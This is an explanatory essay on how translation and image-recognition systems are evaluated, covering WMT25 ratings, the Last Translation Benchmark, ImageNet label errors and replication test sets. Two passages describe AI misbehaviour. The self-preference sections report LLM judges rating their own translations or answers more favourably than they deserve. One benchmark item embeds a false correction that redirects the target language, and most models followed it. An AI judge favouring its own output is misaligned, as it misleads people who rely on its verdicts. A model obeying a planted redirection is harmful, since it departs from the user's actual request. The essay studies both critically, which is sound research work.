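For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9.8 and the human reference 9.6. WMT's significance test ranked Gemini first and the reference second, which, taken literally, means that Gemini translated better than the human.

A professional translation should not score below 10 out of 100. The agency's work may have been very poor, in which case Gemini only matched a bad translation. Or the raters may have expected a different dialect or spelling, been unable to judge the texts well, or misunderstood the scale, in which case their ratings are not evidence about either translation. Neither case supports a claim that Gemini is as good as a competent translator.

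The other rating data also suggest that something went wrong. The correlation between raters was 0.17, so one rater's scores account for only about 3% of the variation in another's. The raters marked fewer errors per segment on average than the Icelandic raters (0.2 minor and 1.2 major, compared with 3.2 and 1.7), yet gave far lower scores. They may have marked whole passages as single errors.

The decisive problem with the result is the score of the reference. A significance test can't fix this, because it is only meaningful if the ratings measure quality. Agreement between raters was also low, at 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese, but that alone would not invalidate the result, because raters have little variation to agree about when nearly every score is close to zero.

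Automatic scores don't solve the problem with the human ratings. The organisers considered learned metrics and LLM judges unproven for Maasai, so they ranked systems by chrF++ alone, which compares each output with the same reference that raters scored at 9.6. They also found that systems often answered in Swahili, an unrelated language that many Maasai people speak. The organisers describe the Maasai translations as largely unusable, which may be right, but the ratings are too unreliable to show how bad the translations were or which system was best. A new evaluation could include text originally written in Maasai, to check whether the raters give good Maasai a high score.

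### Bhojpuri, and whether the gap is closing

The Bhojpuri results show that the same method can work in a language with limited data. WMT again recruited four raters from the platform it used for Maasai, but this time their agreement was 0.85. Agreement may be high partly because any rater would recognise a few terrible systems, including Shy-hunyuan-MT, which scored 1.7. Even so, the reference scored a plausible 92.6, and the ratings clearly separated most of the systems. Gemini scored 94.9, significantly above the reference. chrF++ was again the only automatic metric, and it correctly ranked Gemini first.

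Tens of millions of people speak Bhojpuri, mainly in India and Nepal. It is closely related to Hindi and uses the same script, so models can probably apply much of what they learn from Hindi to Bhojpuri. The Bhojpuri result is therefore a poor guide to languages that have no close relative with plenty of data.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the gap is narrowing for some languages. Alastruey and colleagues report that the number of languages models "understand sufficiently well" has risen from about 200 to over 400. Translating into these languages is harder. On BOUQuET, the new model beats NLLB-200 by 6.2 points from English into the low group, but by only 1.3 points into the very low group, and it trails by 0.6 points into the zero group. These results exclude closed commercial models such as Gemini, which led most of WMT25, so they may understate what the best systems can do.

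WMT26 is unlikely to show whether machines match human translators in Icelandic or Estonian, because its organizers planned to use corrected or selected machine output as references instead of independent human translations.

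## The Last Translation Benchmark: examples chosen because leading systems fail them

The WMT25 organisers used a program to pick texts it predicted would be difficult. For the Last Translation Benchmark, published in September 2026, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues instead asked people to find or write texts that leading systems translate badly, and accepted a text only if most of the systems failed on it. The first version has 3,456 examples involving 109 languages.

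### How an example gets in

A contributor enters a text and a correct translation on a website, which then shows translations by up to ten systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google Translate. The contributor looks for errors that the systems share and writes one or more verification rules, each stating something a correct translation must get right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the verifier, checks each translation against each rule and answers only "pass" or "fail". A translation must satisfy every rule to pass. The contributor can submit the example if the human translation passes and at most two machine translations do.

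Another contributor fluent in the languages then reviews the submission. The reviewer checks that an expert translator with the same input could produce a passing translation, and that the errors are noticeable and significant. For example, "We looked for a match" would be unfair without context, because "match" could mean a game or something to light a fire with. Contributors could use a language model for ideas, but reviewers typically rejected examples written by a model because their rules were too generic or missed the main difficulty.

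Dynabench, a 2021 project, also collected examples that were hard for models of the time, but for classification tasks, where an answer can be checked against a single label. The Last Translation Benchmark needs the rules because a translation can't be checked that way.

The 244 contributors could become co-authors once they had ten accepted examples. The mix of languages reflects who took part more than what people usually translate. Telugu appears in 299 examples, more than Chinese, Spanish or French, while 31 languages appear in only one example each. Almost three quarters of the examples are translations into English. Google, OpenAI and Cohere, whose models the benchmark tests, gave financial support.

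### From "two new nurses" to a rule

One English-to-Czech example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse is *sestra*, which also means "sister" and is feminine. English "nurses" can be men or women, so the translator has to infer from the men's record that these two are men.

Google Translate wrote *dvě nové sestry*, and both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote *dvě nové zdravotní sestry*. All three translations describe two women. The contributor wrote *dva noví zdravotníci*, with masculine forms throughout. The rule is not to translate "nurse" as *sestra* or anything similar, because that implies the nurses are women. Human raters gave each machine translation 0 out of 100 and the contributor's translation 100.

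This example shows why Zouhar and colleagues prefer rules to general quality ratings. A judge may have the same weakness as the translating model, but given the rule, it only has to check for the wrong word, which it can do even if it couldn't have translated the sentence correctly.

The example also shows how narrow a rule can be. *Zdravotníci* means health workers, which is a little broader than nurses, but the rule doesn't check for that difference. A translation could pass despite a mistake elsewhere in the sentence.

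For contrast, the paper includes a passage from WMT26, apparently about a racehorse that was "travelling beautifully". Google Translate used the Czech verb for going on a journey. Raters scored its translation 70, the lowest of the four they saw, but an automatic metric gave it 86.0, the highest. You can't tell from either score what the problem is. Zouhar and colleagues consider most of the errors marked in this passage subjective, although the choice of verb looks like a real mistake.

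### What makes the examples hard

The texts average only 19 words, so length is not the main difficulty. Zouhar and colleagues used a language model to help label each example with its sources of difficulty. The most common labels were metaphor (1,082), cultural references (986) and words with several meanings (946). Some examples require brief thought about the sentence's purpose. Most systems translated the Italian for "How do you say *formaggio* in English?" as "How do you say cheese in English?", which already contains the answer.

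Other examples are closer to puzzles. One requires translating an English sentence written without vowels into German that also has no vowels. Another begins with a false correction that changes the target language to Japanese, and most language models followed it instead of translating it into French. The paper attributes such examples to the game-like format, which rewards people for defeating the systems. But the labels for unusual or misleading constructions occur only 318 times, so at most about a tenth of the collection are tricks.

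Many of the difficulties lie in understanding the source. A Hindi idiom that literally refers to the difference between 19 and 20 means that two options are practically the same. Llama 4 Maverick translated it into English as a difference of "19-20 thousand" and also kept the numbers in Czech. Zouhar and colleagues had a language model adapt 100 examples to five new target languages. After automatic checks and human review, about 31% of the adapted examples were usable. Examples that depended on features of the target language, such as grammatical gender, were harder to transfer.

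### Low pass rates and high marks from judges

To compare systems, Zouhar and colleagues selected 911 text-only examples, partly for difficulty and partly to balance the language pairs. They tested 29 systems, including 19 that contributors had never seen on the website. The table shows pass rates with Gemma 4, a Google model with public weights, as the verifier. The last column shows the average score, from 0 to 100, that six LLM judges gave the same translations without seeing the rules.

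| Translation | Shown to contributors | Pass rate | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 99.1% | 77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 43.8% | 84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | 34.4% | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | no | 21.0% | 82 |
| Kimi K3 | no | 17.9% | 78 |
| Gemma 4 | yes | 12.0% | 76 |
| Google Translate | yes | 2.9% | 60 |

These results don't include newer models such as Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, which Tencent tested on WMT26.

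The benchmark is far from saturated. For the five best systems, the index from the first section is about 0.006, in the "very low" band. However, the judges' scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna are within three points of each other and suggest that these systems' translations need only light proofreading. All six judges scored Gemini 3.1 Pro above the human translations.

Learned metrics did worse. A version of COMET that uses no reference translation ranked the human translations below all 29 systems and put Google Translate second. For these texts, then, a tie on a general metric would be weak evidence that the systems were equally good.

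Pass rates depend less on which model verifies the translations. Across six verifiers, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate ranged from 37.4% to 43.8%, and the same three systems came first, second and third every time. The verifiers make mistakes, however. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite failed 10% of the human translations, all of which had to pass to enter the benchmark.

### Judges that favour their own translations

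Self-preference is an LLM judge's tendency to rate its own output more favourably than it deserves. It matters for translation contests because the judges are often also competitors. GPT-4.1 and Command A, the two LLM judges used in the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, were also among the systems compared.

Zouhar and colleagues measured self-preference as the difference between the rank a model gives its own translation and the average rank other models give it, divided by the number of systems. With ten systems, 10% means the model ranks its own translation one place higher than the other models do on average.

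| Model | As a judge | As a verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 28.2% | 8.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 20.2% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −8.3% | −8.9% |

The rules reduced self-preference in the first five models by about half or more, but did not remove it. As a verifier, for example, GPT-5.4 Mini passed more of its own translations than of any of four other systems, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, though all five other verifiers ranked it below those four.

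Part of the reduction may come from the scoring. Most translations of a hard example fail, so a model has fewer chances to move itself up the ranking than it would on a scale from 0 to 100.

The measure also relies on the other models' average ranking being correct, which is doubtful when they share blind spots. The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is especially hard to interpret because it is negative, even though Gemini's scores look like self-preference. As a judge, Gemini gave its own translations an average score of 95.4, higher than it gave any others, including the human ones, while none of the other five judges ranked Gemini first.

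Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a stricter test in which a computer program could establish the right verdict. One of their benchmarks, IFEval, contains instructions such as "no commas". Another, LiveCodeBench, checks computer code with tests. They looked only at answers that had failed a criterion and counted how often a judge wrongly passed them:

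self-preference ratio = rate of wrong passes for the judge's own answers / rate for answers by unrelated models

If a judge wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was significantly above 1 for eight of twelve judges, including 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio probably compares small error rates. On IFEval, the ratio was above 1 for eleven judges, but the difference was significant for only two.

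Objective criteria therefore don't guarantee an impartial judge. Pombal and colleagues also found that scoring by separate criteria produced about as much self-preference as a single overall score, while Zouhar and colleagues found a clear reduction. The rules in the translation benchmark may work better because they name the likely error. The two papers also measure different things, since one counts verdicts known to be wrong and the other compares rankings. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of five judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

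On the Last Translation Benchmark, self-preference matters most in the middle of the table, where a few percentage points can change a system's rank. It doesn't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro leads, because Gemini passed 39.3% of its own translations, a lower share than four of the five other verifiers passed.

### Noticing a difficulty and resolving it

A system might fail an example because it can't produce the right translation, or because it doesn't notice that the obvious one is wrong. To tell these causes apart, Zouhar and colleagues had language models translate the examples again with the rules in the prompt. They also had the models write their own rules before translating.

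| Condition | Pass rate | Judge score | MetricX without a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary translation | 7.2% | 68.5 | 81.7 |
| Rules written by the model itself | 12.9% | 69.5 | 81.1 |
| Rules written by the contributor | 89.8% | 86.0 | 79.7 |

When the models were given the contributors' rules, their average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. Some increase was inevitable, because the verifier used the same rules as its criteria. But the judge scores, which don't depend on the rules, also rose, by 17.5 points, so the translations probably improved in general. MetricX, a learned metric, gave them a slightly lower score.

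What a model's success after reading a rule shows about its abilities depends on the rule. The rule for the nurses excludes one Czech word without supplying another. A model that succeeds after reading it must already know a suitable masculine word, so it originally failed to notice or use the clue. In a Catalan example about a new employee, the rule explains that calling someone "a melon to be opened" means that nobody knows how they will turn out. A model may succeed there only because of that explanation. Other rules require a creative pun but leave the translator to invent it. The average of 89.8% combines all these cases, so it doesn't show that models already had the knowledge to translate nearly 90% of the examples.

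The small gain from self-written rules is more informative. The pass rate rose by less than six points, which Zouhar and colleagues attribute to the extra reasoning. If the models could identify the difficulties when asked to look for them, they should have been able to write useful rules and follow them, so they seem to lack either the ability to spot what is difficult or the knowledge needed to describe it. A user who knows what makes a text difficult could get a much better translation by adding a sentence of explanation, but someone who can't read the source text usually won't know what to add.

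### What a low pass rate says about translation

Contributors chose the examples because systems failed on them, so the top score of 43.8% doesn't show that translation is far from solved. Suppose two systems each mistranslate 10% of ordinary sentences, and their errors are unrelated. On a test made only of sentences that the first system mistranslates, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%.

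The admission rule has a similar effect. It allows at most two of the ten displayed systems to pass each example, so their average pass rate can't be much above 20%, however good they are on other texts. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, which the website also used, the ten systems averaged 10.8%. The rule doesn't limit any single system's pass rate in this way, because the same two systems could pass every example.

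Even so, the contributors found weaknesses that current systems share. None of the 19 systems that weren't used to select the examples passed more than 21%. Some are close relatives of the displayed models and probably make similar mistakes, but Kimi K3, from a different developer, passed only 17.9%.

The human pass rate of 99.1% depends on selection too. Every human translation had to pass before its example could enter the benchmark, and the same person wrote the translation and the rules. A fair comparison would need translators who worked from the source text alone.

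Zouhar and colleagues partly addressed this by asking 22 other people to score competing translations of 317 examples with contrastive ESA, first without the rules and then with them.

| Translation | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 57.7 | 45.3 |
| Google Translate | 39.4 | 27.7 |

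The human translations led Gemini by 4.4 points without the rules and by 22.7 with them. Raters may have missed real errors until they read the rules, much as crowd workers missed errors in the 2018 Chinese-to-English evaluation. Or the rules may have led them to give more weight to something they had considered minor. Because the same people rated the translations twice in the same order, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

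Without any help, the raters did notice large differences between machines, and they ranked the systems much as the verifiers did, which supports using the rules to rank systems. The size of the human lead over the best system is less certain. Gemini's score of 77.0 also suggests that many of its failures involved only a word or phrase in an otherwise good translation, which a pass-or-fail score gives no credit for.

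None of these numbers measures how often users meet such problems. If 1% of ordinary sentences posed similar difficulties, a system that failed on 56% of those sentences would mistranslate about one sentence in 180 for this reason, or about one in 18 if 10% did. Contributors made an average of ten translation attempts for each valid example, which suggests that failures take some effort to find, although some attempts were probably revisions of the same text. The errors Tencent counted in text from actual use are better evidence about everyday quality.

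Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, calling the benchmark "a stress test rather than an estimate of typical translation quality". They argue that a stress test is still useful because ordinary test sets no longer show where strong systems fail. Specialised tests, such as those for idioms or gender, cover only difficulties that researchers already know about, and automatic searches for difficult texts often produce unnatural ones. Speakers of many languages can contribute problems from their own experience, and the rules record exactly what went wrong. The maximum score is also meaningful, since a perfect system could pass every example.

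A higher score may not mean better translation. The examples, human translations and rules are public, so future models may train on them. A new model also has an advantage over the displayed ones, because nobody chose the examples for its mistakes. Zouhar and colleagues plan to add examples that newer systems fail, which should keep the benchmark difficult. But if each version targets the best systems of its time, the top score could stay near 40% for years while translation improves, so only comparing scores on the same version can measure progress.

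## ImageNet: a score near the ceiling, faulty labels and new photographs

Image classifiers came close to the maximum score on ImageNet, their main benchmark, years before translation systems did on theirs. Researchers have since relabelled ImageNet's test pictures several times, collected new photographs using the original method, and checked whether models that do better on ImageNet also do better at practical tasks.

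### How ImageNet came to look solved

From 2010 to 2017, research groups competed in the yearly ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, using the same training pictures and test set. The contest measured top-5 error, the share of pictures for which none of a system's five guesses matched the recorded label. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winning results for selected years.

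| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A system without deep learning | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

AlexNet's success helped to bring neural networks back into fashion. After 2017 the contest no longer included classification.

People compared these results with a human error rate that came from one person. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky and colleagues describe an annotator who practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 test pictures, with 13 example photographs of each category on screen. This annotator's top-5 error was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same pictures. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 pictures, got 12.0% of 258 test pictures wrong.

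*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015), by He and colleagues at Microsoft, reported an error of 4.94%, the first published result below the human annotator's 5.1%. (The textbook credits ResNet, which came later that year.) The margin of 0.16 points is too small to show that the model was more accurate than even this one person, whose error on 1,500 pictures has a 95% interval of about 4.0% to 6.2%. The Microsoft researchers cautioned that the result did not mean machines saw better than people in general. The human errors came mostly from fine distinctions, such as between the 120 kinds of dog, and from not knowing that a category existed.

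Researchers kept using ImageNet after the contest, but they usually report top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess, on the validation set of 50,000 pictures. The best models reached about 83% in 2018 and 88% in 2020. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) measured 91.3% for EVA-02 after leaving out pictures that show none of the 1,000 categories. EVA-02 was the leading ImageNet model on the leaderboard of timm, a popular library of image models.

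### What the labels got wrong

ImageNet's builders searched the web for pictures of each category and asked crowd workers whether each picture showed it. The workers were not offered other labels, so someone asked whether a picture of a feather boa showed a quill might well say yes. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras and colleagues had annotators consider other labels as well. For nearly 40% of the pictures, the annotators chose another label at least as often as the recorded one.

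Many of those pictures contain several objects. A photograph of a desk may also show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, all of which are ImageNet categories, but only one answer counts as correct. Some categories are duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the validation set to address these problems. Together, six models proposed an average of about seven labels per picture. The researchers kept the recorded label where every model agreed with it. Five people then judged each proposed label for the remaining 24,889 pictures. This left 46,837 pictures with at least one acceptable label, and the researchers discarded the other 3,163. A model's first guess counts as correct if it matches any acceptable label.

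The original labels reached 90.02% when scored in the same way, as if they were a model's answers. Two models did slightly better, with 90.55% and 90.54%. On this evidence, the two models' answers described the pictures better than the original labels used to grade them. The margin is small, and models supplied the candidate labels, which may have helped them a little, although the original label was always a candidate too.

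As models improved, gains on the old labels were also matched by smaller gains on the new ones. One extra point on the old labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller reduced the manual work in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) by having a program flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets for people to check. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, and the true share may be higher because the program can't flag every error. Despite the paper's title, the models' overall ranking stayed the same after the researchers removed or corrected the errors.

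Volkov and colleagues carried out the most thorough audit. Seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 pictures, drew a box around every object that a viewer would notice at once, and discussed difficult categories as they went. They concluded that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the pictures have more than one valid label, and 3.8% show none of the categories. The same group's *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reported an earlier, partial version of the audit, which covered 625 categories and put the last figure at about 5%.

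These figures are uncertain. The annotators were not specialists in wildlife, which makes up much of ImageNet. In a case study of difficult pictures where the language model GPT-4o gave a different answer from theirs, they accepted its answer about half the time. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the new labels with those of Beyer and colleagues and found that the two sets differ on whether the original label is right for 14% of pictures, a larger share than the pictures with wrong labels.

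### How wrong labels cap and reorder scores

Let e be the share of test pictures with a wrong label. Let a be a system's accuracy on the correctly labelled pictures, and m the share of wrong labels that it happens to reproduce. Its score is then:

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

The table applies this to three invented systems on a test where 6% of the labels are wrong.

| System | Accuracy on correct labels (a) | Wrong labels reproduced (m) | Score |
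|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 94.0% |
| A | 97% | 0% | 91.2% |
| B | 95% | 50% | 92.3% |

A perfect system can't score above 94%. System B scores higher than A even though it recognises fewer objects, because it has learned the labellers' mistakes. B would keep its lead until A was 3.2 points better on the correctly labelled images.

In the audit of ImageNet by Volkov and colleagues, 48,114 pictures contain at least one of the categories, and the recorded label is wrong for 4,150 of them. A system that only named objects present in the picture could therefore match at most 91.4% of the recorded labels, slightly above EVA-02's score of 91.3%. Reaching 91.4% would also take luck, because thousands of pictures contain several valid objects and the system would have to guess which one ImageNet had recorded.

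The published figures imply that EVA-02 reached its score partly by reproducing labelling errors. It matched the recorded label on about 43,940 pictures. On the pictures whose recorded label is correct, it gave an acceptable answer for only 42,570, so at least 1,370 of its matches were with wrong labels. That is a third of all the wrong labels, whereas random guessing among 1,000 categories would match about four. The training pictures were labelled the same way as the test pictures, so a model can learn the same confusions from them. In some of these cases, though, the old label may be right and the new annotators mistaken.

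Beyer and colleagues found a related pattern in pictures with several objects. Most ImageNet pictures labeled "desktop computer" also show a monitor and a keyboard, so a model that picked one of the valid labels at random would choose "desktop computer" for about 30% of them. Two leading models chose it 71% of the time. They had learned which object ImageNet's labels tend to name, which raises their scores without making them better at recognizing objects.

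Correct labels therefore raise some systems' scores more than others'. EVA-02's accuracy barely changes, from 91.33% to 91.38%, while that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rises from 72.5% to 77.6%. GPT-5.4 answered in free text, which a program then matched to the nearest category, so the matching may account for part of its much lower score.

Reordering mostly affects models whose scores were already close. The model Noisy Student led BiT-L by 0.83 points on the old labels, but leads by 0.01 on the labels of Beyer and colleagues. Two weaker models that were 0.11 points apart on the old labels change places and end up 0.37 points apart. Many papers reported differences of this size as progress.

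### Trained people and obvious mistakes

If the labels limit the score, a human score on better labels gives a fairer idea of how much models can still improve. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) spent a year measuring human accuracy this way for *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Three of them checked every first guess that 72 models had made on about 40,000 pictures and marked each as right or wrong. Five people then trained on other ImageNet pictures, wrote a guide to confusing categories, and labelled 2,000 new pictures. An answer counted as correct if it named anything actually in the picture.

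| | All categories | Without dogs | Objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard model | 84.2% | 84.9% | 82.5% |
| Best model of early 2020 | 95.5% | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| Most accurate person | 97.3% | 98.7% | 98.8% |

These figures are for the 1,000 pictures from the original validation set. Overall, the best model did about as well as the people. It beat two of the five, and the best person beat it by a margin that was only just significant (p = 0.037), in a comparison chosen after the results were known. But on the 590 categories of inanimate objects, all five people beat it. The people's errors were concentrated among animals. All five missed the same ten pictures, which showed nine dogs and a monkey. All 72 models missed the same 27 pictures, 19 of which showed objects such as a cup or a nail.

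The average thus combined telling dog breeds apart, which machines do well, with a task that people do better. All five people also outperformed the models of early 2015, by 3 to 9 points, so the original "super-human" claim does not hold once the labels are better and the humans have more training. One weakness is that the five people also wrote the paper and reviewed the answers, although they mixed in models' answers to limit bias.

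By 2022 the best models exceeded 97% on pictures with such multiple labels. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined every remaining mistake made by a few of these models. In nearly half the cases, the model had named something valid that was missing from the labels. But 40% of the answers were obviously wrong to a human reviewer, or roughly one for every hundred pictures tested. The researchers collected 68 pictures with such errors into a test that a good system should pass almost perfectly, but the best models still fell far short.

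Keeping only the pictures that models get wrong, a natural response to saturation, can select many mislabelled ones. Guo tested 66 models trained on ImageNet, and all of them failed on 1,892 validation pictures. Of those with a clear verdict in the new labels, 61% were mislabelled. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what someone building a hard test would want. In ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark built on the same principle, 32% of the pictures from ImageNet have no correct label.

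Another such benchmark, ImageNet-A, has about 10% wrong labels, no more than ImageNet itself, possibly because people picked out clear pictures of single objects from those selected using models. Human review is a similar safeguard for the Last Translation Benchmark.

AI models can't yet check ImageNet's labels on their own. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol check a random sample of the labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. This method caught 47% of the wrong labels, and about a third of the labels it flagged were correct.

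ImageNet scores are close to the ceiling overall, but many models still misclassify a small set of clear, correctly labelled pictures. Guo took pictures that most of the 66 models got wrong and kept the 444 whose label both relabelling projects confirmed as the only valid one. On these, 36 other models averaged 44%.

### A new test set by the old recipe

Overfitting, like faulty labels, can make a score misleading. Years of tuning might have fitted later models to the specific pictures in the validation set. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNetV2, in the same way as the original (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

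Recht and colleagues searched the photo-sharing site Flickr with ImageNet's original queries, for pictures uploaded in about the same period. Crowd workers saw grids of 48 candidates and selected those that showed a given category. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained original ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for the old set and choose ten new pictures per category with a matching distribution. They then removed wrongly labelled pictures by hand, leaving a set of 10,000.

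Every model did worse on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 points. In top-5 accuracy, the best model of 2018 fell from 96% to 90%, about where the contest winner of 2013 had been on the old pictures. Yet the ranking hardly changed. A straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The drop is too large to be chance, because a test of 10,000 pictures has a margin of error of about one point. Overfitting is also unlikely to be the main cause. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the old pictures, so overfitting would have made their gains smaller on the new set than on the old one. Between AlexNet and the best model of 2018, accuracy rose by 26 points on the old set and 28 on the new one.

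Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why the ranking survived. Suppose each picture has a difficulty, normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a skill s. If the chance of a correct answer depends only on skill minus difficulty, then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A harder test set has a larger μ. Every classifier scores lower on it, but the order stays the same. Applying the inverse of Φ to the accuracies should turn the relation between two test sets into a straight line. The last column of the table applies this conversion to some of the published scores.

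| Model | Old set | New set | Drop in points | Drop after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, a method from before deep learning | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| PNASNet, best on the old set | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

After conversion, the drop is nearly the same for all four, as if the new pictures were harder by a fixed amount. Recht and colleagues read the slope above 1 as a sign that better models are more robust, but the converted scores weaken that claim, because the better models lose slightly more. This could reflect a little overfitting, though far too little to account for the progress since AlexNet. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that the data can't rule out a form of overfitting that affects every model about equally.

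### How much harder were the new pictures?

Recht and colleagues also built an easier version from the candidates that workers had selected most often. Average accuracy on this version was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. Small choices in collecting pictures could therefore shift scores by about 14 points, more than most differences between models. The main version was supposed to avoid this problem by matching the original set's selection frequencies.

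*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that the matching itself made the new pictures harder. Each picture's selection frequency was a noisy measurement because it came from about ten workers. The Flickr candidates were mostly poorer than ImageNet's pictures, which had already passed a selection, so a candidate that scored as high as an ImageNet picture was more likely to owe its score to luck.

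Engstrom and colleagues compare this to sorting coins. Suppose someone has one pile of coins that always land heads and another of fair coins, flips every coin ten times, and keeps the fair ones that came up heads each time. Those fair coins now have the same record as the coins that always land heads, and only more flips can reveal the difference.

In a simplified version of their argument, the new set is a mixture of pictures like ImageNet's and pictures like the unfiltered candidates. The share of ImageNet-like pictures is n / (n + k), where n is the number of workers per picture and k depends on how varied the candidates are. If k is 4, that share is 71% with ten workers per picture and 91% with forty.

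Engstrom and colleagues then showed each picture to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures, up from the 71% that Recht and colleagues had measured, and 80.7% for the new ones, up from 73%. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimate that only 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remain unexplained, with a margin of 1.5 points.

The dispute is about the size of the models' weakness, since both papers attribute most of the drop to the pictures and find little sign of overfitting. But the experiment by Shankar and colleagues suggests that the new pictures were not harder for everyone. Half of its 2,000 test pictures came from ImageNetV2, and all five people scored within a point of their accuracy on the old pictures. The models in the comparison lost 5 to 8 points, even with every valid label accepted. The new pictures may have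 been harder for machines and for crowd workers making quick choices, but not for trained people with a guide and 100 examples per category.

Wrong labels also account for part of the drop. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 labels are wrong. In *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), Anzaku and colleagues relabelled the set and found that 57 models were consistently more accurate on pictures with a single valid label.

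### Unusual views and the limits of the straight line

ImageNetV2 tried to reproduce the original photographs. For *ObjectNet*, released in 2019, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues instead randomized the background, rotation and viewpoint. Web photographs tend to show objects in their usual place and from a typical angle, so a model can score well by relying on such patterns. Recognition systems performed 40 to 45% worse on ObjectNet than on other benchmarks.

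ObjectNet's labels come from the way the photographs were taken, so they should be more reliable than labels added to web pictures later. An object can still be unrecognisable in a particular photograph. Volkov and colleagues put the number of wrong labels at 436 or more among the 18,574 pictures they examined, far too few to explain the drop in accuracy.

Accuracy can drop sharply on a new test while the ranking of models stays stable, and Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that this is common. Across variants of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark, a model's accuracy on the original test strongly predicted its accuracy on the new one. The same was true for satellite images and wildlife photographs. The relationship changed little with the model's design, the amount of training data or the length of training.

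The exceptions included some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 pictures and a set of tissue samples called Camelyon17. The difficulty model above describes each classifier's skill with one number. One number can be inadequate when a new test depends on something the old one hardly measured, because two classifiers with the same original score may then differ on the new test.

### Six practical datasets

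The tests so far evaluated models on new pictures without further training, but developers often take a model trained on ImageNet and train it further on their own pictures and categories. Earlier research had found that better ImageNet models made better starting points for this, but it mostly used datasets that also came from the web.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, repeated the test on six datasets collected for practical purposes. They used 19 models with ImageNet accuracies between 57% and 83% and tuned each one's training extensively. The table covers only models above 70% on ImageNet. The slope is the points gained on the task for each extra point on ImageNet.

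| Dataset | Task | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Animals in automatic photographs | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| SIIM-ISIC | Melanoma in skin photographs | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava | Diseases in leaf photographs | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| APTOS 2019 | Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EuroSAT | Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

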